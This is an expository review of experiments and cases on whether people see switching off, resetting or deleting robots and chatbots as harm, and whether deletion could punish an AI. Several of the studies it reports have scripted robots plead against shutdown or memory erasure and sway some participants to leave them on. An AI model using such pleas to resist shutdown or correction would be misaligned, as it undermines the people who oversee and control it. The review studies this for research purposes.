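# Whether people see switching off or deleting a robot as harming it, and whether deletion could punish an AI

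## What do switching off, deleting, harming and punishing mean for a machine?

When a robot or other AI system injures someone, somebody has to decide what happens to the machine. The law mostly doesn't address the machine itself. In the United States, a person injured by a home robot can bring a product liability claim against the companies behind it, according to *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a practising litigator's article on Mondaq. Some legal scholars have proposed punishing the AI itself, with deletion as the equivalent of the death penalty. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) questioned whether the public would accept deletion as a punishment, since people may not see it as harmful. Their doubt involves two separate questions: whether people think a machine can be harmed, and whether they think it can be punished.

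*Menina de cinco anos perde quatro dentes após ser atingida por robô* (2026), a report by the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP, describes a five-year-old girl in China who lost four teeth when a humanoid robot hit her. Nine months later there was still no agreement on compensation. Suppose, going beyond the report, that the robot's owner offers to wipe it, perhaps as a precaution or as a kind of justice for the girl. Whether this would harm or punish the robot depends largely on what he means by "wipe".

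### What an owner can do to a robot

People use the words "wipe", "shut down", "kill" and "get rid of" loosely. "Shutting down" a robot can mean pressing its power button for the night, or it can mean a company withdrawing the product for good. These acts differ in what disappears and in whether anyone can bring it back.

| Act | What goes | What stays | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Activity, while the power is off | Body, program and memory | Switch it on again |
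| Reset | What the machine has learned or remembers | Body and original program | Only from a backup |
| Deletion | The program, memory or learned numbers that make the system what it is | The body, if it has one | None, once no copy survives |
| Physical damage | A part, or a function | Usually the program and memory | Repair |
| Destruction | The whole body, and any data stored only there | Copies held elsewhere | A new body, if such copies exist |

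The line between reset and deletion is less sharp than the table suggests. Mondaq describes home robots that keep changing after purchase, including Figure 03, a humanoid that learns in real time and that the company Figure AI placed in homes for testing in late 2025. A factory reset would erase whatever such a robot had learned in one household and leave a machine much like a new one. An owner who thinks of his robot as the one that knows where the cups go might say the reset had removed the robot, even though the product is still in his kitchen.

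Damage and destruction affect a robot's body, which can be its least important part. A crushed robot can carry on in a new body if its maker has a copy of its program and memory, but a robot whose program no longer exists anywhere cannot carry on, even if its body is undamaged.

### Instances, copies and weights

Deleting an AI system can mean several things, because its software can be copied. A modern system consists largely of model weights, the learned numbers that define the model. These are stored in files, which an engineer can copy and load on a thousand machines at once. Each running copy is called an instance. Deleting the system could mean stopping one instance, which ends a single conversation or task while the others continue. It could mean erasing one copy of the weights, in which case the model can still run from any other copy. Or it could mean erasing every copy, which is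 the only way to remove the model entirely. If a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, probably nobody can erase them all.

The same goes for robots that share their software. If the robot that hit the girl ran the same program as every other robot of its type, wiping that robot would leave the program, with any fault in it, running in all the others.

Ungless and colleagues wrote that destroying a self-driving car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of a program does, though they offered this as an intuition for experiments to test. They also asked who "the accused" would be when an AI runs in many places or exists in several versions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that the thing with a coherent set of goals may consist of more than weights. It may also include a shared memory, a context (the text that the model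 is working from) or a swarm of subordinate agents. If a copy of the weights gets out of a laboratory, to use the paper's example, it is far from clear that the agent has got out with it. By the same reasoning, erasing a set of weights may remove only one part of an agent, and erasing its memory while keeping the weights may remove more of it than an engineer would suppose.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how users recognise Anthropic's chatbot Claude, distinguishes the abstract model, one run of it on a computer, a conversation, and the larger body of software that supports them. Philosophers disagree about which of these should count as a being that others can wrong, and about which changes such a being would survive. The paper adds that an average user may feel able to recognise Claude without having answered any of these questions. A survey participant who agrees that a company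 should "delete the AI" may likewise picture any of the three acts, or nothing so definite, and a researcher who leaves "delete" undefined cannot tell which.

### Harm, wrong, unpleasantness and damage

If the owner goes ahead and a bystander objects, the objection could rest on any of four judgements. Studies of how people treat robots often don't distinguish between them.

The bystander may think that the wipe harms the robot. To harm a being, in this sense, is to make it worse off for its own sake, which is possible only if things can go well or badly for it. *Moral Status*, a philosophical analysis, explains this in terms of interests, which others can promote or set back. Paintings and cars have no interests. Someone who scratches a car damages property and wrongs its owner but doesn't harm the car in this sense.

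Property damage is therefore a different complaint, and it hardly arises here because the robot belongs to the man who is wiping it. The bystander might instead think the wipe is wrong for reasons unrelated to the robot's welfare. Erasing its memory could destroy the record of how it came to hit a child, and her family may need that record in the dispute over compensation. Or the bystander may find the wipe unpleasant to watch, especially if the robot has a face and asks the owner to stop. People are similarly reluctant to tear up a photograph of someone they love, though they don't believe the photograph suffers.

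Wrongness is the judgement most easily mistaken for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status as mattering, to some degree, for one's own sake. A moral patient is a being with moral status, so its interests count and others can wrong it. According to the entry, we should not infer moral status from the wrongness of an act. Immanuel Kant, on one reading, objected to cruelty to animals because it might lead people to mistreat humans. On that view, kicking a dog is wrong but does not wrong the dog. A person who disapproves of kicking a robot may reason the same way.

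Whether someone thinks deleting a robot harms it also doesn't show whether they grant it moral status. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer hold, for quite different reasons, that death is not very bad for most animals. Someone who agreed could still think that a rabbit matters for its own sake, even though a painless death does it little harm. Likewise, someone could regard a robot as a moral patient and see no great harm in erasing it.

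Surveys can only measure what people believe about a robot. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, distinguishes whether people see a robot as a moral patient from whether it can be one, given its capacities, and whether it ought to count as one. She defines a perceived moral patient as something that an observer believes can benefit or suffer at the hands of others. Banks asked 442 US residents to write short stories in which a human treats a robot well or badly. One idea that came up was that treating a robot in a way that violates its warranty is unfair to the robot, which Banks likens to violating a human's right to healthcare. An owner would more likely think of the repair bill, and the story alone does not show whether the writer had in mind unfairness to the robot or the expense to its owner.

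### Minds that plan and minds that feel

Whether people see something as a moral patient depends a good deal on what kind of mind they think it has. Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for attributing mental capacities to a being. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) gives the usual account of it, based on 2,399 web surveys in which people compared thirteen characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain, or one personal judgement, such as which character the respondent liked more.

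A factor analysis, a statistical method for finding ratings that rise and fall together, sorted eighteen capacities into two groups. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and six others. Agency consisted of self-control, morality, memory, planning, thought, emotion recognition and communication. People tend to rate robots differently on the two. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people may perceive a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear.

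Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgements. How much people thought a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Reluctance to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. If this pattern holds for machines, people would think that a robot that seems to plan but not to feel could deserve punishment but couldn't be hurt by it.

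The evidence for that is weaker than the correlations make it seem. They cover thirteen characters, only one of them a robot, Kismet. Respondents judged which of two characters deserved punishment *more*, so Kismet could rank above a frog even if nobody thought it deserved any. The question about harm was "which one would it be more painful for you to harm?" This measures how unpleasant the act would be for the person doing it, so it uses one of the four judgements in place of another. The wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both dimensions, so people's reasons for not wanting a thing destroyed may differ from their reasons for not wanting to hurt it. Psychologists have since disputed whether two dimensions are enough.

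### What counts as punishment

Philosophers generally start from a well-known definition of punishment that goes back to H. L. A. Hart, Stanley Benn and Antony Flew. Brown Coverdale and Wringe give it in *Non-Paradigmatic Punishments*: punishment is hard treatment (a burden or loss) that an appropriate authority inflicts on an offender in response to wrongdoing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised March 2026) adds that punishment must express condemnation. A parking ticket costs money and may deter, but it is only a penalty because it need not express society's censure. The burden must also be part of punishment's purpose, so a punishment that burdened nobody would fail. Taxes take people's money too, but the burden is not their purpose. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* points out, it would be better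 if the state could pay for roads without burdening anyone.

Neither definition needs the word "harm", and the Stanford entry deliberately avoids it. Some theorists say that punishment aims to harm the offender. Others answer that it might leave him better off on balance, or that it need not be intrinsically bad for him, so "burdensome" is the safer term. A person who sees no harm in deleting an AI could therefore still think that deletion can be a punishment. Theorists also disagree about whether the offender must mind the burden. If a prisoner grows so used to his cell that he no longer objects to it, on one view he is still being punished, because people typically find such treatment burdensome; on another he is not. Such cases are marginal among human prisoners but would be normal for a machine that feels nothing.

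Police can appear to arrest a robot without imposing any burden on it as punishment. In Macau in March 2026, two police officers led away a humanoid robot that had startled an elderly woman, one of them with a hand on its shoulder, and people online joked that it had been arrested. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robot escorted away by police after startling elderly woman in Macau*, the officers returned the robot to its operator, a man in his fifties, and reminded him to be careful with such devices in public.

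Researchers have sometimes worded their questions as if destroying a machine were equivalent to punishing a person. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Adam Waytz and co-authors that measured blame after an accident partly by asking whether the engineer deserved to be "punished", the company "punished financially", and the self-driving car "destroyed". Participants who wanted the car destroyed may have wanted to punish it, keep it off the road, or scrap a faulty product.

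Those motives correspond to different purposes, of which theorists of punishment usually name five:

- Retribution gives the offender a burden that he deserves for the wrong.
- Deterrence uses the threat of punishment to discourage the offender, or everyone else, from offending.
- Rehabilitation, or reform, changes the offender's motives so that he chooses not to offend again.
- Incapacitation puts the offender in a position where he cannot offend, whatever he would choose.
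- The expression of condemnation declares publicly that the act was wrong.

Some theorists deny that incapacitation is a punitive aim, since it restrains a dangerous person and would do so just as well if he didn't find the restraint a burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions that punishment may benefit onlookers by satisfying their wish to see a wrongdoer suffer, which may keep them from taking private revenge. The owner who offers to wipe his robot could be offering the girl's family that satisfaction. Whether they would feel it depends partly on what they believe the wipe does to the robot.

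## Do people think switching off a robot harms it?

Switching a robot off is milder than deleting it, because its program and memory stay intact. Ungless and colleagues base their doubt about deletion on this milder case, writing that "it has been shown that being turned off is not seen as inherently harmful".

The one source cited on this question is a laboratory experiment at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) investigated whether people treat a robot like a person when turning it off. They started from media equation theory, which says that people automatically apply the social rules they use with one another to computers and other media. The theory is hard to apply to switching off because people don't do this to one another. The nearest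 human equivalents the researchers could think of were killing someone and putting someone to sleep.

### The experiment with Nao

Eighty-nine people took part, but technical problems left the researchers with 85. Of these, 56 were women, nearly all were students, and the average age was under 23. Most of the students were taking technical degrees, so they may have been more comfortable with machines than the general public.

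Each participant spent about ten minutes alone in a room with Nao, a small humanoid robot. First they planned a week, with the participant holding up cards for activities such as swimming or going to a concert. Then the robot asked questions, such as whether the participant preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers said they were testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's replies from a script.

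The robot made conversation with some participants, telling them that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself and was looking forward to its birthday. With others, it noted each answer and went on to the next question. Horstmann and colleagues call these the social and functional interactions.

At the end, a voice from a loudspeaker told the participant that saving the data might take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nobody had mentioned this during the tasks, though the experimenter had pointed out the on/off button in passing beforehand. The robot then told 43 participants, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared "that it will not brighten up again". It stayed silent for the other 42.

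Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). Because only 43 people heard the plea, it is less certain how many people in general would give in to one (the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 to 45 per cent). Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference to the choice.

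The researchers also used video recordings to measure how long people waited before they first pushed the button. This left out the 14 who never tried, as well as one person who hadn't understood the announcement and another who had forgotten how to switch the robot off. People waited 10.00 seconds on average after a plea and 4.69 seconds when the robot was silent. Most of the difference came from one of the four groups:

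| Average wait before the first push | Robot pleaded | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| After the social interaction | 6.19 seconds | 5.05 seconds |
| After the functional interaction | 14.36 seconds | 4.28 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would find the sociable robot hardest to switch off. Their explanation is that participants who had spent ten minutes with a businesslike robot were confused by its sudden outburst of fear and needed time to make sense of it, while those who had already heard about the robot's birthday were used to it talking about personal things.

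The average of 14.36 seconds could easily have been different, though. The reported averages imply that it comes from about 14 people, and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times varied, is 15.39 seconds. Since nobody can wait less than zero seconds, a spread larger than the average means that a few people waited very long. One person who waited a minute would account for more than four seconds of the average.

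### How a guess became a finding

None of this measures whether people thought that switching off harmed the robot. In discussing their paper's limitations, Horstmann and colleagues write that many participants "probably did not perceive" switching off as harmful to the robot unless it objected with fear. They give this as a reason for future research to look at treatment that people clearly see as harmful. Seven years later, Ungless and colleagues presented this guess as something that "has been shown", leaving out "many", "probably" and the exception for a robot that objects.

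Ungless and colleagues also wrote that participants "only hesitated" if the robot said it was afraid of the dark, which they took to mean that it would suffer. The waiting times don't quite support this, because the plea lengthened the wait significantly only after the functional interaction. After the social interaction, people who heard the robot beg took about a second longer than people who heard nothing.

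Journalists drew the opposite lesson from the same experiment. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reported that participants struggled to switch Nao off and that 13 "refused to comply", although the loudspeaker had given them an option, not an order. The article also quoted Christoph Bartneck, a prominent researcher in human-robot interaction, as saying that people perceive robots to be "somewhat alive". Readers could conclude from this one study either that people can hardly bring themselves to switch off a robot or that they see no harm in it.

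The participants' explanations come closest to evidence about harm. The researchers asked the 14 who left the robot on to explain their choice, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether the robot would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

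The eight who felt sorry for the robot come closest to seeing harm, but they seem to have pitied it mostly for its fear. A 21-year-old man wrote that a good human doesn't want to put anything or anyone in a position to experience fear. He may well have thought that frightening the robot harmed it, but that doesn't mean he thought being off would harm it, and he might have happily switched off a calm robot. The six who respected its will may not have been thinking of harm at all. A doctor who treats a patient without consent wrongs him even if the treatment leaves him better off, and a person could object to overruling a robot on the same grounds.

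The researchers put the same questions to the larger group, the 71 people who did try to switch the robot off, but the paper presents only the reasons for leaving it on. The claim that people see no harm in switching off a robot mainly concerns those 71. Some of them may have written that Nao is only a machine, others that it would soon be back on, and others that they thought they had to do it. These answers would have different implications for deletion, since someone who sees no harm because the robot will be switched on again might think quite differently about erasing it.

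Everyone also rated their scruples about switching the robot off, on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 101 (very big ones). The average was 39, with a standard deviation of 36.5. Answers spread evenly over the scale would have given a standard deviation of about 29, so an unusual number of people must have answered near one end or the other. A good many probably had no scruples and a smaller number had strong ones. The paper doesn't separate the people who heard the plea from those who didn't, so we can't tell from the average how people feel about switching off a robot that makes no plea. Scruples are also about whether an act is wrong, not whether it causes harm.

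### What hesitation can and cannot show

A participant who pushes the button four seconds after hearing the offer may see no harm in it, but she may also think she has been asked to do it. Horstmann and colleagues had participants rate the loudspeaker's sentence from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). The average was 2.92, so many of them must have heard something like an instruction.

People follow instructions they dislike, often without showing it. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, Riddoch and Cross (2021) told 65 people in Glasgow to strike a humanoid robot, then interviewed them. The experimenter stopped participants once they stood up to strike the robot, so nobody hit it. In the interviews, 37 people said they hadn't wanted to hit the robot but had thought doing so was an essential part of the experiment. Only three had refused. If the researchers had recorded only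 behaviour, they would have concluded that most participants weren't much troubled.

People may also switch off a robot out of habit, as they do with other machines they have finished using. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that participants did this with the silent robot because the tasks were over and they remembered that Nao was a device. Someone who acts out of habit hasn't judged the act harmless, because they haven't considered whether it does harm. Even when the request was to hit a robot with a mallet, four people in Glasgow told Riddoch and Cross that everything had happened so quickly that they simply did as they were told.

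A slow response is just as hard to interpret. Researchers have treated hesitation as a sign that a robot seems alive at least since a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and others, in which switching the robot off also erased its memory and personality. According to Riddoch and Cross, Bartneck and a co-author conceded a year later that this interpretation had no empirical basis and that they had offered it to stimulate discussion. In the Glasgow interviews, people gave other reasons for hesitating. Thirty said they had needed time to take in the task, 25 were thinking about what the robot cost, and 18 were distracted by the mallet, which some had expected to be plastic. Thirteen worried that the robot might react. Seven were working out how to do the most damage, and the length of their delay would not distinguish them from someone who couldn't bear to hurt the robot.

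Pressing a power button doesn't break anything expensive, so the worry about damage that can make people hesitate to hit a robot doesn't apply to switching one off. They may still be puzzled by the task or wonder what the experimenter wants. Sympathy probably plays some part too. Riddoch and Cross mention an experiment by Kate Darling and colleagues in which people with more empathic concern took longer to hit a small robot bug. So hesitation may partly reflect concern for the robot, but nobody can tell how much from how long it lasts.

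In the German experiment, several details suggest that the longest delays had more to do with puzzlement or curiosity than with sympathy. Technology enthusiasts waited longer when the robot objected, whereas people with little interest in technology took about the same time whether it objected or not. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the enthusiasts were curious about what the robot would do next. People who liked the robot more reported more stress afterwards, but liking it had no detectable effect on how long they waited. People were also slowest to switch off the businesslike robot, which they liked less, whereas we would expect sympathy to make them slowest with the one they liked best.

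The timing analysis also leaves out the 13 people who gave in to the plea, because they never pushed the button. They were presumably among the most reluctant, so the average wait after a plea covers only people who switched the robot off despite it.

The study's biggest gap is that it has no ordinary device for comparison. All its figures are for Nao, and people might also take 4.69 seconds to turn off an unfamiliar printer. Participants weren't used to the robot's button either. Of the 71 who tried to turn Nao off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and eleven needed help from the experimenter. Timing stopped at the first push, so it excluded any fumbling afterwards but included the time people spent remembering what to press. Horstmann and colleagues recommend a comparison with a non-interactive device. Giving the printer the same plea could also show whether people respond to the words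 or to the robot that speaks them.

### A similar plea in Hungary

*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), from the University of Debrecen, is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers tested 106 students, most of them women, with a later model of the Nao robot. Each participant worked with the robot on a simple route-finding task, as its supervisor, its equal, or just someone talking to it. When the participant was about to switch it off, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

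This time the experimenter had plainly told participants, before the task began, to turn the robot off at the end. Thirty-five people, or 33 per cent, still didn't do it at once, which is very close to the 30 per cent in Germany. The share varied little by role, from 28 per cent of supervisors to 36 per cent of those who had only talked to the robot. The effect of the plea therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether people are instructed to switch the robot off or politely offered the choice. Every participant in Debrecen heard the plea, so the researchers couldn't show how many people would have failed to switch off a robot that didn't plead, though the single case among 42 in Germany suggests that there would have been few.

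The 35 also include people who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that they could safely turn Nao off without harming it. Judging by the description of the procedure, everybody seems to have switched it off in the end. So "left it on" may often mean that someone stopped to ask, which people do for many reasons, including a conflict between two instructions.

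A robot's plea not to be switched off can apparently work without the threat of a permanent end. In the German experiment, the robot said it was scared that it would not brighten up again, which one woman remembered as a fear of not waking up. Its plea therefore suggested that switching off might be permanent. The students in Debrecen had found Nao inactive on the table and switched it on themselves, so they had seen that it could be switched back on. It told them only that it feared the dark, yet a third of them held back. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

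It is unclear why the robot's plea works. Students who reported more tension after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on, and those who had felt more comfortable with it were more likely to switch it off. Őrsi and colleagues consider whether the tense participants were too shocked to do anything or did what a frightened agent asked of them, but say they can't tell which from their experiment. In the interviews, 51 participants expressed surprise and 27 uncertainty, while ten dismissed Nao with remarks such as "But it's just a robot."

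The waiting times in Debrecen are again hard to interpret on their own. The average was 19.6 seconds, almost twice the German figure for a robot that pleaded. Even the quickest group took 8 seconds on average, according to the abstract of Őrsi's dissertation, *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai* ("Some psychological aspects of human-robot interactions"). But the Hungarian average includes the people who didn't switch the robot off, and they generally took longer to decide, especially if they had been its supervisors. Supervisors who did switch it off were relatively quick. A long wait could come before either decision, so the combined average is a poor measure of how reluctant people were.

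Őrsi and colleagues also summarise a 2019 experiment by Spatola, in which a person asked for the robot to be switched off and the robot protested. Participants who believed that the mind is separate from the body were more likely to turn it off, presumably because they doubted that hardware could have a mind. This is consistent with people's reluctance depending partly on whether they think the robot has a mind that could be harmed. But the same participants also tended to have more negative attitudes towards robots, so they may have switched it off because they disliked it.

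### A robotic arm that "died" or "went to sleep"

In all of these experiments the robot spoke, and in the German and Hungarian ones it had a humanoid body. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) instead used an industrial robotic arm that did not speak. Forty undergraduates in Israel sorted screws by length for about two minutes while the arm stood on the table in front of them. The arm nodded when they sat down and occasionally bent over the screws, as if it were following the work. Afterwards the researcher asked each student to turn the arm off with a power switch, to "prevent overheating".

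For 20 students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally do when a robot shuts down, and the arm collapsed. For the other 20, the arm first folded slowly in on itself, in a movement an animator had helped design to look like falling asleep. The researchers balanced the two groups for gender and attitudes towards robots. They then had the students rate the arm on questionnaires, interviewed them with open questions such as "Describe your experience", and counted how many described the shutdown in negative terms.

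Seventeen of the 20 who saw the arm collapse used negative terms, mostly words for death, such as "lifeless" and "dying". Only three of the 20 who saw it fold up did; the rest said things like "It was going to sleep." Some of the first group were upset. One woman called the collapse tragic and "kind of sad", and another said the arm had looked helpless. The students also rated the folding arm as more alive (3.09 against 2.68) and more intelligent (3.61 against 3.05). They found it somewhat more likeable, though that difference was borderline (p = 0.05).

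Both groups pressed the same switch, and the only difference they saw was in the arm's last few seconds of movement. Nothing suggests that one shutdown harmed the arm more than the other. This gives some support to the word "inherently" in the claim by Ungless and colleagues, because the loss of power alone didn't make people speak of death. But nearly everyone did speak of death when describing the ordinary shutdown, the kind that robots actually have.

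The students may not have meant their descriptions literally, and Oberlender and Erel didn't ask them whether the arm had been harmed. People say that a phone has died without thinking that anything bad has happened to it, and "It looked like it was dying" describes only how the arm looked. An arm that suddenly goes limp can also look broken, and at least one of the descriptions counted as negative was about a fault rather than a death ("I thought it broke down for a moment"). Oberlender and Erel also point out that they interviewed the students straight after the shutdown, before the students had time to calm down, and that some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

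Their ratings expose a weakness in the usual reasoning about robots that seem alive. Bartneck and his co-authors argued in 2007 that switching off a robot wouldn't matter to people who didn't perceive it as alive. Even if that is true, people who do perceive it as alive may not think that switching it off harms it. In the Israeli experiment, people were less bothered by the shutdown of the arm that seemed more alive. Sleep normally does living things no harm, so someone can think of a robot as a creature of some kind and still believe that it loses nothing by being off for the night.

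The German, Hungarian and Israeli teams did not ask participants whether switching off a robot harms it, and a researcher who wanted to know would have to ask. The researcher could start with the assurance that the Hungarian experimenter gave to undecided students, and give it to a random half of the participants before the robot spoke. If they then held back as often as the other half, belief in harm would be an unlikely reason. The researcher could also repeat the procedure with a talking printer, and afterwards ask participants separately whether the machine was worse off, whether it was wrong to turn it off, and whether doing so was unpleasant. Participants would also need to know that the machine's memory would survive.

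## Do people judge permanent deletion differently from switching off?

Two people can both be comfortable switching off a robot and still disagree about erasing it. One thinks nothing can make a robot worse off, because it is only a thing. The other sees it as some sort of creature and would be appalled at its deletion, but doesn't mind switching it off because they expect it back in the morning with its memory intact. Experiments on switching off can't distinguish these views, because both people would switch the robot off.

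Reluctance to switch a robot off doesn't show that people would object to deleting it. In the German experiment with Nao, people seem to have pitied the robot mainly because it sounded frightened, but an engineer can delete a program while it isn't running and can't show fear. If deletion harms a machine, it does so by taking away things such as its memories, its character or whatever it would have done next. That loss is more abstract than fear, and people may respond to it differently.

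Evidence about deletion therefore has to come from cases in which a machine permanently lost something, or people believed it would. At least two laboratory experiments have staged such a loss. Companies have also discontinued or altered chatbots that people were attached to, and many of those people wrote about it.

### A cat robot that would forget everything

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment at Eindhoven University of Technology in which participants read beforehand that they would play a game with a robot and then switch it off, erasing all its memory and personality forever. The experiment fairly closely copied a scene from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL sings the song quoted in the paper's title while an astronaut pulls out its memory modules.

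The robot was iCat, a talking cat 38 centimetres tall that can move its eyebrows, eyelids and mouth. It worked with each participant for eight minutes on Mastermind, a game of finding a hidden combination of colours. The researchers varied whether the robot's suggestions were clever or poor, and whether it was agreeable or disagreeable. The agreeable robot asked politely whether it could make a suggestion, while the disagreeable one insisted that it was its turn.

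The experimenter then told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, and the robot began to beg. The off switch was a dial. As the participant turned it, the robot's speech slowed down, as HAL's does, and it sped up again if the participant turned the dial back.

Forty-nine people took part, but a software fault and other irregularities left the researchers with 38. All 38 switched the robot off. They differed in how long they took, from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached "off":

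| Average time to switch off | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clever suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |

People took almost three times as long to switch off the clever, agreeable robot as the one that was neither. Cleverness and agreeableness each made a statistically significant difference, though cleverness only just did (p = .048). Each clever version had only eight participants, and the times for the clever, agreeable one varied widely (a standard deviation of 23 seconds). Bartneck and colleagues warn that interpreting results from so few participants requires great care.

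All of the participants expected to erase the robot. No comparison group expected it to be unchanged when it was switched back on the next day, so the experiment can't show how much of the delay was due to the erasure. Bartneck later told Popular Science that people hesitate particularly when the robot would lose its memory or personality. That may be true, but his 2007 experiment didn't test it.

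Other experiments don't support the idea that permanence makes people slower to switch a robot off. The Eindhoven participants took about 19 seconds on average across all four groups. The Hungarian students who heard Nao say it was afraid of the dark averaged 19.6 seconds, although nobody had told them it would lose anything. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the Hungarian one includes people who left the robot on.

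The Eindhoven participants were also more obedient. Around a third of the people who heard Nao's plea in Germany and Hungary left it on, at least at first, but nobody in Eindhoven refused to erase iCat. (With 38 people, the true share of refusers could still be as high as 9 per cent.) The experimenter left the Eindhoven participants alone with the robot, didn't press them after giving the instruction, and would have let them leave it on, although Popular Science reported that an observing scientist had forced them to erase it. A likelier explanation than coercion is that they had read about the erasure before the game and had eight minutes to get used to the idea, while the announcement and the plea took the German students by surprise.

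The experiment shows that the prospect of permanent loss isn't enough to make people hesitate for long. The rude robot that played badly was also going to lose its memory forever, and people took less than 12 seconds to switch it off, including any time they spent listening to it beg. They may have hesitated longer over the clever, friendly robot because they thought losing its personality was a greater loss. Or they may have found it harder to refuse a partner who had been helpful and polite, which is closer to the explanation that Bartneck and colleagues give and would apply equally if the robot were only being switched off temporarily. They weren't merely reluctant to end a pleasant game, because participants enjoyed playing more with the robot that played badly.

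What people said to the robot may be more revealing than how long they took. In a report on the public radio station KAZU (2013), Bartneck recalled participants arguing with the robot and telling it that they were sorry but it had to be done. People normally apologise to someone they think they have wronged, but they also apologise out of habit, and these participants may have been sorry for ignoring the robot's request rather than for destroying its personality.

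### A robot that lost its memory during a game

In *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2015) devised a scene in which a robot says it fears losing its memory and then loses it. This is a reset in this report's terms, because the robot itself survives.

At the University of Manitoba, each participant solved a Sudoku with Nao, the same small humanoid robot as in the German experiment, while it chatted about the weather or the participant's studies. After about five minutes the robot began to twitch and stutter, and later to talk nonsense. Within twenty minutes it said that it had a computer virus and was worried that a repair would erase its memory. If the participant wanted to fetch the researcher, the robot asked them not to. A few minutes later the researcher came in anyway, acting bored, and pretended to press a reset button on the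 robot's head. About ten seconds later, the robot introduced itself in a different voice and asked the participant's name.

Participants then rated how strongly they felt each of 24 emotions, such as "sympathetic", "troubled" and "sad", from 1 to 5. The ratings of the twelve who had watched this scene added up to 66 on average. The average total was 55 for another twelve, who had played with a healthy robot until the researcher stopped the session for lack of time. Those totals are about 2.8 and 2.3 per emotion, so the reset didn't leave people distraught.

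The eleven-point difference may not be due to the loss of memory at all, because the healthy robot also had no virus and expressed no fear. A robot that begged to keep its memory and was allowed to keep it might have produced the same score as the one that was erased. The participants also only watched, and Seo and colleagues point out that people might respond differently if they had to do the erasing themselves.

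A more informative comparison comes from other participants, who went through the same scene with an animated Nao, either on a computer screen or on a live video display that made it appear to sit on the real table. These robots had the same virus, voiced the same fear and lost the same memory, but participants scored only 55 and 56, no higher than people who had seen nothing bad happen to a physical robot. If the thought of a mind losing its past had moved people, the animated robots should have moved them too. Participants seem to have responded mainly to the robot's physical presence.

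This suggests that strangers may feel little about deleting a program that has no body, although the evidence is thin. Each group had 12 to 14 people. The animated robots also looked smaller and made no motor noise. The figures for the physical robot are identical in both comparisons, down to the standard error, so the same twelve people probably account for both. If those people were unusually sympathetic, both comparisons overstate the difference.

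None of the participants had known the robot for more than half an hour. Seo and colleagues wanted research on longer relationships, but advised against deliberately erasing someone's long-term companion to observe the reaction. Software companies have since created similar situations.

### When a company closes or alters a companion

An AI companion is a chatbot designed for a lasting relationship with its user, as a friend or often as a romantic partner. In September 2023, the company behind one such app, Soulmate, announced that it would shut the app down. For *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death, but most also coped by saving their companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform.

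The company did the same thing to all of these users, but whether they believed it had destroyed their companion depended on what they thought the companion was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports Banks's finding that people who thought the companion could be moved tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app grieved its death as permanent.

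*What happens when your AI girlfriend dies?* (Dawson, 2023) describes a Finnish IT specialist, "Felix", who told his chatbot girlfriend Samantha that the new rulers of her world were shutting it down and that he had to rescue her. He talks as if he were acting for her sake, though the rescue also got him his girlfriend back. Another user's behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest. According to the online magazine Futurism, she asked her companion Allur whether she should replicate him elsewhere. The chatbot told her not to, and she held her own mourning ritual the day before the app closed. She gave up a chance to keep something like her companion, apparently because she thought his wishes counted. This doesn't mean she thought the shutdown harmed him, since someone who lets a dying friend refuse treatment may also believe that death is no longer bad for him.

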